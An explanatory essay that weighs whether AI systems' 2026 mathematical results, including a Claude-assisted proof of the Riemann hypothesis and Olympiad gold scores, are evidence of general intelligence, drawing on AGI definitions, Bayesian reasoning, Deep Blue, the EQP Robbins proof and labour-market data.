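# Is solving a hard mathematical problem evidence of general intelligence? How to weigh mathematical results against economic effects

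## What is being inferred, and from what

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work people can do. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the term caught on among computer scientists in the late 1990s and early 2000s, partly as a reaction to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers felt that colleagues building machines for single games had lost sight of the original aim, a broadly capable machine, and they wanted a separate term for it. Researchers never agreed on what the term should cover.

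That disagreement began to matter in 2026, when AI systems settled a series of open mathematical problems within about six months. The series ended with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Levent Alpöge found using Claude, a model made by his employer, Anthropic. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes those six months.

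The American labour market was calm, and working life looked much as before for most people who already had a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, put September's layoffs at 1% of payrolls and the four-week average of new unemployment claims at 195,000, which the bank Goldman Sachs called the lowest in the series' history. Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month up to October, according to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), and some of those jobs were in building data centres for AI. Hiring is weak, however, and Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect may be showing up there.

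Prominent people drew opposite conclusions from the Riemann proof. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that there was still no fully self-driving car, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, argued that the proof exceeds the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. In a post covered in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he wrote that models may still lack knowledge and context elsewhere, but "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". The critic Gary Marcus disagreed, reasoning in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the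 help of Claude* (2026) that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a human mathematician to guide the work. The four disagree about what follows from the theorem, which none of them disputes, and they are partly answering different questions.

### Mathematics, cognitive work, jobs

Someone who hears that a machine has proved a famous theorem might conclude that it is very good at mathematics, that it is good at most cognitive work, or that it could replace most workers. People arguing about AGI often switch between these claims, but the proof is much stronger evidence for the first than for the other two.

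It supports the claim about mathematics almost directly. Many recent proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that the argument establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this statement is the famous problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, two Lean organisations vouched for both the proof and the statement within a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

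So the correctness of a result is rarely in dispute, but it is harder to decide who or what deserves credit for it. The "system" in such a report is usually more than a model answering a question. It may be an agent, a running copy of a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. The model also runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A gifted mathematician may have chosen the line of attack. The system's reliability is unclear too. When OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Without the failure rate, readers can't tell whether a system succeeds once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, which would be very different abilities.

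The theorem does not establish that whatever produced its proof would also produce a sound legal brief or a workable project plan, but extending the inference to most cognitive work requires that further premise.

The claim that AI can replace workers needs still more evidence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates this ability from general intelligence. It uses "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, more effectively and more cheaply than people. A machine could match an educated adult at every mental task and still cost too much to employ. Employers also have other reasons to keep staff. Lichtenberg cites a list of eight by the political writer Richard Hanania, the first of which is "To have people to boss around." The distinction is a problem for sceptics as well as enthusiasts, because a calm labour market is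 direct evidence about replacement but only indirect evidence about general intelligence.

### Three definitions of AGI

Whether a theorem is evidence of general intelligence depends on what general intelligence means. Some researchers reject the concept. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, whether artificial or natural, because different problems require different abilities, and these can conflict. Those who define it tend to do so by economic output, breadth of ability or the capacity to learn.

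**Economic output.** OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though the company's April 2026 principles give the idea less emphasis, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Hardly anyone earns a living by proving theorems, so a proof can count as evidence of AGI in this sense only if it indicates abilities that other work also requires. Marcus's objection applies to the "highly autonomous" part of the definition, because a proof that needed months of expert steering is poor evidence of autonomy, whatever it shows about skill.

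The charter's wording concerns what systems can do at work, not what employers have done with them so far, so a year without mass layoffs does not contradict a claim to have met it. It also leaves open whether manual work counts. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) recounts that early definitions included making coffee and fixing cars. Most of the field narrowed its definitions to computer tasks when robotics lagged behind. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered a purely commercial test, $100 billion in profit, under which proving a theorem would not count. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

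**Breadth of ability.** Their own standard is the well-educated adult: a system counts as AGI if it has at least the same range of mental abilities and is at least as good at each. To make this measurable they borrow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew from about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each a weight of 10%, and adapt tests designed for people. A score of 100 means AGI. These are their results for two OpenAI models, in points out of ten:

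| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

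GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in October 2025. The tests cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and one sample item is to work out how many pens Janet has after a trip to the shop. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add nothing to the mathematics score, because the standard is what well-educated adults can do, and that does not include proving the Riemann hypothesis.

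A theorem might also earn a little credit for on-the-spot reasoning, which Hendrycks and colleagues note is used in advanced mathematics. GPT-5 was three points short in that category. If an examiner awarded all three for a proof, the total would rise from 57 to 60. That would be generous, because one of the missing points is for working out a hidden sorting rule from simple feedback, which is not much like proving a theorem.

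The equal weights can be disputed. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It gets nine points for speed, yet one may doubt that anything unable to retain new information across sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. But no change of weights would make proving a theorem stronger evidence of general intelligence. Doubling the weight of mathematics would only raise the credit that GPT-5 had before any of the famous proofs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper that sorts AGI definitions into families, says that this family requires parity across the full profile, while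 the systems tested in 2025 were very strong in some abilities and had almost no strength in others. The scores are a year old and later models may do better, but the improvement that matters will be in the abilities that scored low.

**Capacity to learn.** In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, and argues that skill itself is the wrong thing to measure. The measure has to account for what the designers built in (priors), how much practice the system had (experience), and how far the tasks differ from anything it practised (generalization difficulty). If two systems have the same priors and the same practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

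Chollet worries that developers can use large amounts of data to give a program skill without intelligence. His example is a program that stores a huge number of game situations, each with a suitable move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it can master any video game, yet it learns almost nothing it can use elsewhere. He concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn many unfamiliar tasks.

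By this measure, a theorem's value as evidence depends on what went into proving it. An open problem has one feature that Chollet wants in a test, because developers do not have the answer to train on. It may also be far from past practice. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March, as quoted by Understanding AI, that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution seems to require new mathematics or an undiscovered connection between old areas. But practice is easy to generate in mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and earns a reward when an automatic check accepts one. Lean can run these checks as often as developers like. An impressive proof could therefore result from a very large amount of practice, and nobody can work out the efficiency without knowing that amount.

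LeCun's remark about driving is easier to understand in these terms, because he was comparing a 17-year-old's 20 hours of practice with the "billions of hours of training data" available to car makers. One reader replied that the 17-year-old had trained for 17 years. That is a fair point, and Chollet asks for priors and experience to be counted in this way.

### How far a theorem should shift an opinion

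Definitions settle what the claim is. How strongly an observation supports the claim is a matter of probability, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(observation | general) / P(observation | not general)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are a person's odds before the observation, and posterior odds are their odds after it. P(observation | general) is the probability of the observation if the system is generally intelligent, and P(observation | not general) is the probability if it is not. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however surprising the observation is.

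The formula has no term for difficulty. A narrow system is less likely to prove a harder theorem, but so is a general one, and only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If a system trained for mathematics and little else would find the proof about as often as a generally intelligent system, then the proof is almost no evidence of which kind of system found it. Under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, the ratio could fall below 1 for a very hard theorem, since a machine at the level of an educated adult would probably fail where a specialised prover might succeed.

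This seems counterintuitive because our intuition comes from judging people. Nobody is born knowing chess, as Chollet points out, so a person who plays it brilliantly must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have learned much else instead. For people, the probability of a great proof without general intelligence is close to zero, so the ratio is enormous. But a machine can reach the same result by a route that no person could take. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine with a given exam score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with that score can do.

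The inference then depends on what "not general" includes. Marcus offers one possibility, a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers are checkable, "with no generality whatsoever". For an intermediate possibility, the blogger thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That would be a broad ability, and by Yudkowsky's account a dangerous one, because it includes improving AI itself. It would still leave out a lot of ordinary work whose results can't be definitely tested, such as Understanding AI's examples of planning a wedding and producing a podcast. A mediocre performance at either might distinguish these hypotheses better than another theorem would.

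A famous proof is still some evidence of general intelligence. It is strong evidence against the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. If that view were true, the models would not be general, so evidence against it should raise the odds of generality somewhat. The increase is small for a reader who already expected superb mathematics from a system with uneven abilities, and larger for one who thought that mathematics of this kind would come last.

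The same arithmetic applies to the calm labour market. A new technology takes time to come into wide use after it first works, a delay called the diffusion lag. Goldman's economists, whom Lichtenberg cites, think AI will displace workers mostly in the next downturn, just as clerks and machine operators lost their share of employment in steps during past recessions. If they are right, the labour market would have been calm in 2026 with or without a generally intelligent system, so the calm is weak evidence against one. The evidence will grow stronger the longer the calm lasts while such systems are on sale, especially if a recession passes without the expected losses.

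## Chess and the Robbins conjecture, 1996–1997: hard for people, done by narrow programs

For years, people expected that a machine would need general intelligence to master the hardest intellectual tasks, and chess was a favourite example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that programs might someday beat everyone at chess, but that they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than mere chess programs. He thought they would be as moody as people, and that one might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

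Hofstadter was in effect saying that a program without general intelligence had almost no chance of playing unbeatable chess. If he had been right, a computer's victory over the world champion would have been very strong evidence of general intelligence. Davis revisited the prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov in February 1996. Kasparov won, but the machine could already beat almost anyone else, and Davis considered the prediction thoroughly disproved.

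### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It chose each move by searching ahead from the current position through its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for several turns. An evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number, then scored the position at the end of each sequence. Deep Blue worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the first move of the sequence with the best result.

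Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. In three minutes, that comes to 36 billion positions against 360. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so examining every move would use up 36 billion positions in fewer than seven half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player). Chess programs look further ahead by skipping some positions. Once one reply shows that a move is bad, the program can ignore the other replies to it, which in the best case doubles the depth it reaches in the same time. Deep Blue typically looked about twelve half-moves ahead, and much further along forcing lines such as a series of checks.

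Deep Blue's evaluation function combined thousands of features of a position, such as king safety and pawn structure. The program also had an opening book, a store of good early moves that grandmasters had helped prepare.

None of this was any use for another task. The special chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, and the formula and the book were about chess too. Search is a more general idea, but someone has to supply exact rules and a good way of scoring positions, and the number of possibilities has to be manageable. It did badly even at the board game Go, where a turn offers about 250 moves and 36 billion positions would cover fewer than five half-moves. Davis points out that Deep Blue could not answer elementary questions about chess itself, such as what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square will ever be on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move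 diagonally.)

People use intelligence to play chess. Davis attributes Kasparov's win in 1996 to his ability to step outside the game, find Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. A year later, a stronger machine beat him without that ability. According to a summary by the AI researcher Drew McDermott, quoted in Dubuque's *brute-force vs. intuition* (1996), experts interviewed by the New York Times after the first match disagreed about whether the machine was intelligent. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said it was, while most of the others took its relative success to mean that chess requires no intelligence. Hofstadter came to believe that we learn nothing from Deep Blue about how people play chess (Longreads, *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*).

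### How EQP proved the Robbins conjecture

Between the two matches a computer program settled an open problem in mathematics. The problem concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of logic, in which x + y can stand for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In 1933 the mathematician Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to generate all its laws. Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. Herbert Robbins, at Harvard, suggested replacing the third with a simpler one:

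n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

This is easy to check in ordinary logic. The part inside the outer brackets reads "neither x nor y, or neither x nor not-y", which is true exactly when x is false. It therefore amounts to "not x", and the outer n turns it back into x. The hard part was proving the converse, that any system obeying Robbins's three equations also obeys all the other laws of logic. Robbins conjectured that this was true, but neither he nor Huntington could prove it. The logician Alfred Tarski also worked on the problem and gave it to his graduate students.

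People reduced the Robbins conjecture to a smaller problem before a computer solved it. Obermiller (1997), a magazine profile of the mathematician Larry Wos, describes how his colleague Steve Winker brought him the conjecture in 1979 at Argonne National Laboratory. Wos proposed adding extra assumptions to see which would be enough to finish the proof. Winker asked what that would tell him as a mathematician. "Nothing," said Wos, "But as a gambler it tells you a lot." With the help of computer searches, Winker then proved by hand that the conjecture holds for any system containing two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). The remaining step was to show that every system obeying Robbins's equations contains such a pair.

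William McCune, also at Argonne, gave this task to his program EQP, short for "equational prover", on 2 October 1996. To find a proof by contradiction, EQP took Robbins's equation, added the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and derived consequences until two of them contradicted each other. At each step, it found a part of one equation that matched one side of another, and replaced that part with the other side. McCune had built the rules about order and grouping into the matching, so EQP did not spend time deriving rearrangements of the same sum.

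Two long expressions can still match in very many ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives an example in which EQP's restrictions reduce the matches from 1,044,569 to 139. The program also threw away any equation above a set size. It produced a proof after eight days on one workstation processor, using about 30 megabytes of memory. The problem had been open for more than 60 years, and the proof took 15 steps by the U.S. Department of Energy's count. McCune and several outside mathematicians checked it by hand. A related program then reconstructed it in a form that an independent proof checker accepted, much as Lean checks proofs today.

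In 2000, every known proof of the Robbins conjecture was still based on the one found by the program EQP, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation*. Kauffman's *The Robbins problem* (2001) filled in the details of EQP's proof and changed the notation so that people could follow it.

### "Reasoning power"

Wos told the New York Times that the proof was a sign of "reasoning power", and he thought it a far bigger deal than beating Kasparov. He explained that a chess computer solves a single problem when it chooses a move, whereas the Argonne program had used logic and strategy to sort through millions of possibilities. The contrast is weak, since Deep Blue sorted through billions of possibilities for one move. Robbins said he was thrilled. Wos said other mathematicians became defensive because people don't like to think that a machine can do something they can't.

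The Department of Energy, which funded the work, called it a major accomplishment in artificial intelligence and stressed that a "general-purpose program" had done it, whereas earlier attempts on famous theorems had used special-purpose software. EQP was general in the sense that McCune had not written it for this one theorem, but a user had to state the problem as equations. McCune writes in the *EQP 0.9 Users' Guide* (1997) that the program is "not really meant for wide and general use" and seems to work well on lattice-like structures, which include Boolean algebras.

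On the day the Times story appeared, Burkhead (1996) objected in *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post, that a person had given the program its conjecture, and that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is very different from proving one about complex analysis. Even Wos doubted that anything like HAL, the talking computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was near, though he expected automated reasoning to help design circuits and catch blunders such as scheduling two meetings at the same time.

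### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described the general pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined the machinery for sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people use it without effort and hardly notice how much it does. Abstract reasoning, he argued, is recent, and human brains are not yet very good at it.

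If so, how hard a task feels depends heavily on the limits of human brains, and may have little to do with how much general ability it requires. Kasparov had to choose his lines carefully because he could examine only two positions a second. A mathematician working on the Robbins problem can't keep thousands of long equations in mind and try each against the others. Deep Blue and EQP did not have those limits, so they did not need the judgement that people use to get round them. The same was already true of calculators in arithmetic, which, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard notes in an interview with Fortune (2026), multiply four-digit numbers faster than any human.

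Moravec's paradox is a pattern drawn from examples, though, and it has exceptions. Go was hard for both people and the computers of 1997, as was nearly all research mathematics. Conversation is easy for people and was long very difficult for computers, but language models can now do it. So a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to what a machine needs to do it, and does not show that the task is easy for machines either. Many people had thought that Go depended on human intuition before AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Unlike Deep Blue, AlphaGo had learned much of its skill from examples and practice, but it too played only one game.

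### Is research mathematics like chess?

These programs may be a poor comparison for current AI, because developers now train language models on text from every field. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as "a straightforward query to a chatbot". General-purpose models have also reached gold-medal scores in mathematics contests. A chatbot can explain checkmate and talk about poetry too, so Hofstadter's speculation, which failed badly for chess, fits these systems much better.

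But a system that can do many kinds of work can still have a narrow skill. If a model's proofs depend mostly on extra practice on problems with checkable answers, its knowledge of other fields may have contributed little to them. The model is still broad, but testing it on other kinds of work is the way to measure that, and proving a theorem adds little evidence of it.

The theorem adds more than this only if research mathematics requires an ability that chess does not. Dubuque made a good case in 1996 that it does, in a post that he thought needed no revision after EQP's proof. A chess program always has a finite list of legal moves, while a mathematician may need a concept that nobody has defined yet. His example is a theorem by Nathan Jacobson about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication. If every element x of a ring satisfies xⁿ = x for some whole number n greater than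 1, then the order of multiplication never matters in that ring. Programs of the time could prove this for particular small values of n. In the full theorem, n may differ from one x to the next, so a program has no single equation to start from, and Jacobson's proof relied on a deep theory of how rings are built. Dubuque believed that brute force alone would never produce such work.

If he was right, a machine that does produce it has something better than brute force, and that might be useful elsewhere. The Robbins problem gives this argument some support. EQP did the long search, but Wos and Winker had the idea of looking for a more convenient target. They were able to step back from the problem, which is the ability Davis saw in Kasparov. A system that did this itself would go well beyond both 1990s programs. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Jeremy Avigad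 of Carnegie Mellon University explains companies' interest in mathematics by saying that people are recognising that the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with mathematical precision. That makes mathematics one ingredient of general intelligence, which is a weaker claim than that a system good at mathematics must have the rest.

The best argument on the other side is that a computer can check even a very original proof, so a system can fail thousands of times with little loss, both in training and on the problem itself. Benn, in *Brute intelligence*, describes an agent that generates dozens or hundreds of educated hypotheses, tests them, adjusts and keeps searching, which he calls a new form of brute force. Its guesses are far better than those of a blind search, but the method still needs a clear signal of success, which chess and mathematics provide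 and much other work does not.

In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski gives a related example from law. The Prussian Code of 1794 had more than 17,000 articles and was meant to cover every possible legal situation, but it left technical terms undefined, and judges still faced cases it didn't resolve. This is good evidence that nobody can reduce law to axioms, but weaker evidence about language models, which can draft a legal argument without axioms. Legal judgements also lack a reliable check. This is the more serious obstacle, because it makes them harder for a model to practise at the scale on which it can practise proofs.

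Both arguments can be right. Dubuque's argument rules out a blind search through every possibility, but hardly anyone thinks current models find proofs that way. Educated guessing requires a sense of which ideas are promising, and people still dispute whether a model that acquired this sense from millions of checked answers also has it in other areas. A finished proof would look the same in either case, so it would help to know how much the model had practised and whether the decisive change of approach came from the model or, as with the Robbins conjecture, from the people using it.

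## Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025–2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Each country sends six contestants, who work on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and graders expect a complete proof as well as the right answer. About 8% of contestants win gold. Contestants work alone, so a machine that sits the exam under the same rules can't get its decisive idea from a human partner, the way one did with the Robbins conjecture.

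In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the time limit, exploring several possible solutions in parallel. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said in an announcement, reproduced in the forum thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that three former medallists had independently marked its model's proofs and that the model had no tools or internet access.

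The Olympiad confirmed that Google's answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the system that produced them. Readers depend on the companies for information about how they prepared and ran the two models.

Gold was also easier to reach than usual in 2025. In *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025), the Olympiad grader Evan Chen reports solving problem 3 in about an hour, although he normally feels lucky to solve a problem in that position within four and a half hours. Forty-five contestants tied on exactly 35 points. Problem 6, by contrast, was "brutal", so the contest gave little information about where the models' limit lay between the difficulty of problem 3 and that of problem 6.

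Publicly available models scored much worse, below 40% (fewer than 17 points), in tests by *MathArena* (2025), a project that runs models on new competition problems. Even so, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the gold medals were not very surprising. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, had solved one of the moderately hard problems in the best of four attempts.

### From AlphaProof to language models

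The change of method since 2024 matters more to the question of generality than the extra points do. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two systems on the Olympiad problems, AlphaProof and the geometry program AlphaGeometry 2, which together solved four problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result. AlphaProof worked in Lean, so experts first had to translate the problems into that language. The geometry problem took 19 seconds, but others took up to three days, according to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a forum discussion of the result. Like EQP, AlphaProof could help only with problems that were already stated formally. The 2025 systems were language models that were given the same exam paper as the students, and models of this kind can also do non-mathematical work, such as summarising a contract.

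A broad model may still owe its medal to special preparation. Google trained its model further with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, and gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that it had not trained its model specifically on Olympiad tasks. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes a team of three that reached the gold-medal score in two months with general-purpose methods. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's 35 points are better evidence of generality than Google's, but it is still unclear how much mathematics the general training contained.

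At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies claimed full marks: Huawei for a system called Celia, and the social-media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu in Chinese) for a model called dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored full marks. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, calls dots-note-3.0 the lightest model in its family. The press learned of both scores from company statements, but the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul reports in *Premieră mondială* (2026) that the organisers themselves graded the two systems.

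Claims for other models have weaker support. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and announced 42 points for all four. Jurnalul reports that agents based on Claude did the marking. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a separate test in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 got 35 points, seven fewer than Das reported. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 42 points for $3.23 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got 30 points for 12 cents. The median contestant got 16 points. The difference between Kimi K3's two scores suggests that unofficial scores depend a good deal on the run and the marker. It is safer to conclude that several models scored at or near the maximum than to rank them.

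### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

These models began as ordinary language models, which learn from text to predict the next word, and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model attempts a problem 16 times and four attempts end in the correct answer, 204. An automatic check gives each of those four a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, the training software subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word choices in the correct attempts slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less. The software repeats this for a very large number of problems.

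Nobody has to show the model a solution. If the model succeeds more often when it double-checks a step or abandons a dead end, those habits become more common. But if all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check answers easily and the results are hard to dispute. It can compare two numbers, run a program against a set of tests, or pass a proof to Lean. Sixteen attempts at each of 100,000 problems require 1.6 million judgements, which is trivial for a computer but far too many for lawyers marking legal briefs.

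Checking only the final answer is not enough for the Olympiad, because a model can be rewarded for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. AlphaProof avoided this by having Lean check every step. Developers who want proofs in ordinary language need another judge, which can be a second model. BestHub's *100k‑Token Natural‑Language Reasoning Enables a 30B‑A3B Model to Reach Olympiad Gold Level* describes this approach in SU-01, a fairly small model. Its developers first rewarded correct answers and later rewarded complete proofs, which a separate model scored for quality. On a test, SU-01 drafts a proof, looks for faults and revises it. It scored 35 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, the same as the two famous systems.

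### Can the method do without an automatic check?

Wei presented OpenAI's result as a step beyond this kind of training. He described Olympiad answers as "hard-to-verify, multi-page proofs" and said that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut rewards. This would matter a lot for general intelligence, because a model that can learn from judgements of quality might also learn to write briefs or plan projects. The medal would then be early evidence for a method with very wide uses. A commenter on *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* was willing to believe the score but asked since when proofs were considered a good example of a hard-to-verify task.

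OpenAI's team partly agreed with the commenter. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, one member explained the choice of mathematics by calling it "fairly objective" and said that people reach consensus about a proof more easily than about poetry. This is compatible with the commenter's statement, since a proof is harder to check than a number but easier to check than a poem. When two graders disagree about a proof, one can usually point to the line where it fails, while editors who disagree about a poem have no similar test. Moving from numbers to proofs is progress towards work that can't be checked automatically, though much of that progress is still to be made.

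Wei's second argument was about how long tasks take. By his estimates, the best people need about six seconds for a problem from an early benchmark of school mathematics and about 100 minutes for an Olympiad problem. A model that can keep a line of reasoning going for that long might do so on other subjects. That seems plausible for work that is mostly reasoning, but many jobs take a long time for other reasons, such as having to find out what a client wants.

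Later results mostly came from other tasks where answers can be checked well. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that a related Gemini model reached gold-medal level in a university programming contest two months after the Olympiad. This is evidence of ability beyond mathematics, but programming is the other field that best suits this kind of training. In February 2026 OpenAI tried a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems in specialised areas. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Our First Proof submissions* that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". As in professional work, only a few people can judge the result, but they are still judging whether a proof is valid. None of these results tests the method on work where experts disagree about what a good result would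 be.

### Why a medal says more about a person

A university can infer a great deal about a 17-year-old from an Olympiad gold, including things that the exam did not test. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found the same pattern across most mental tests. If the correlation between two abilities is r, a person who is z standard deviations above average in one will typically be about r × z standard deviations above average in the other. For example, if the correlation were 0.5, someone three standard deviations above average in mathematics (roughly one person in 740) would on average be 1.5 above in the other ability, ahead of about 93% of people.

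Early mathematical talent has also been a good predictor of career success in other fields. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, has followed gifted children into middle age. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,650 people who were in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at about 13. Four decades later, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. Those shares are far higher than in the general population, though family background and good schooling probably account for some of the difference.

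The same prediction may not work for a model. A correlation between people's abilities doesn't show what happens when someone deliberately raises one of them. A pupil who spends a year on old Olympiad papers will get better at them, but may not write better essays. Coaching has a limited effect on a person, because time is limited and differences in memory, health and general schooling still affect the result. A developer can give a model many lifetimes of practice in mathematics alone. Developers can also improve a model in general, for instance by making it larger, and scores on different AI benchmarks do tend to rise together. A medal alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model improved in general or only in mathematics.

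### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Years before an AI won Olympiad gold, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether one would. They discussed the question in November 2021, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives their forecasts for the 2022 to 2025 contests. Christiano put the probability of an AI winning gold at 8%, and of one solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the probability of gold at 16% or higher.

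Christiano gave winning gold a higher probability than solving the hardest problem, because a machine might get lucky with the choice of problems. He wrote that the two correlate closely among people, but that for machines the relation looked "quite noisy". A juror from another elite contest agreed, and thought that in 2015 a specialised program might have scored 35 points by mechanical methods without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6. The correlation seen in people could therefore fail for machines even within a single exam, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

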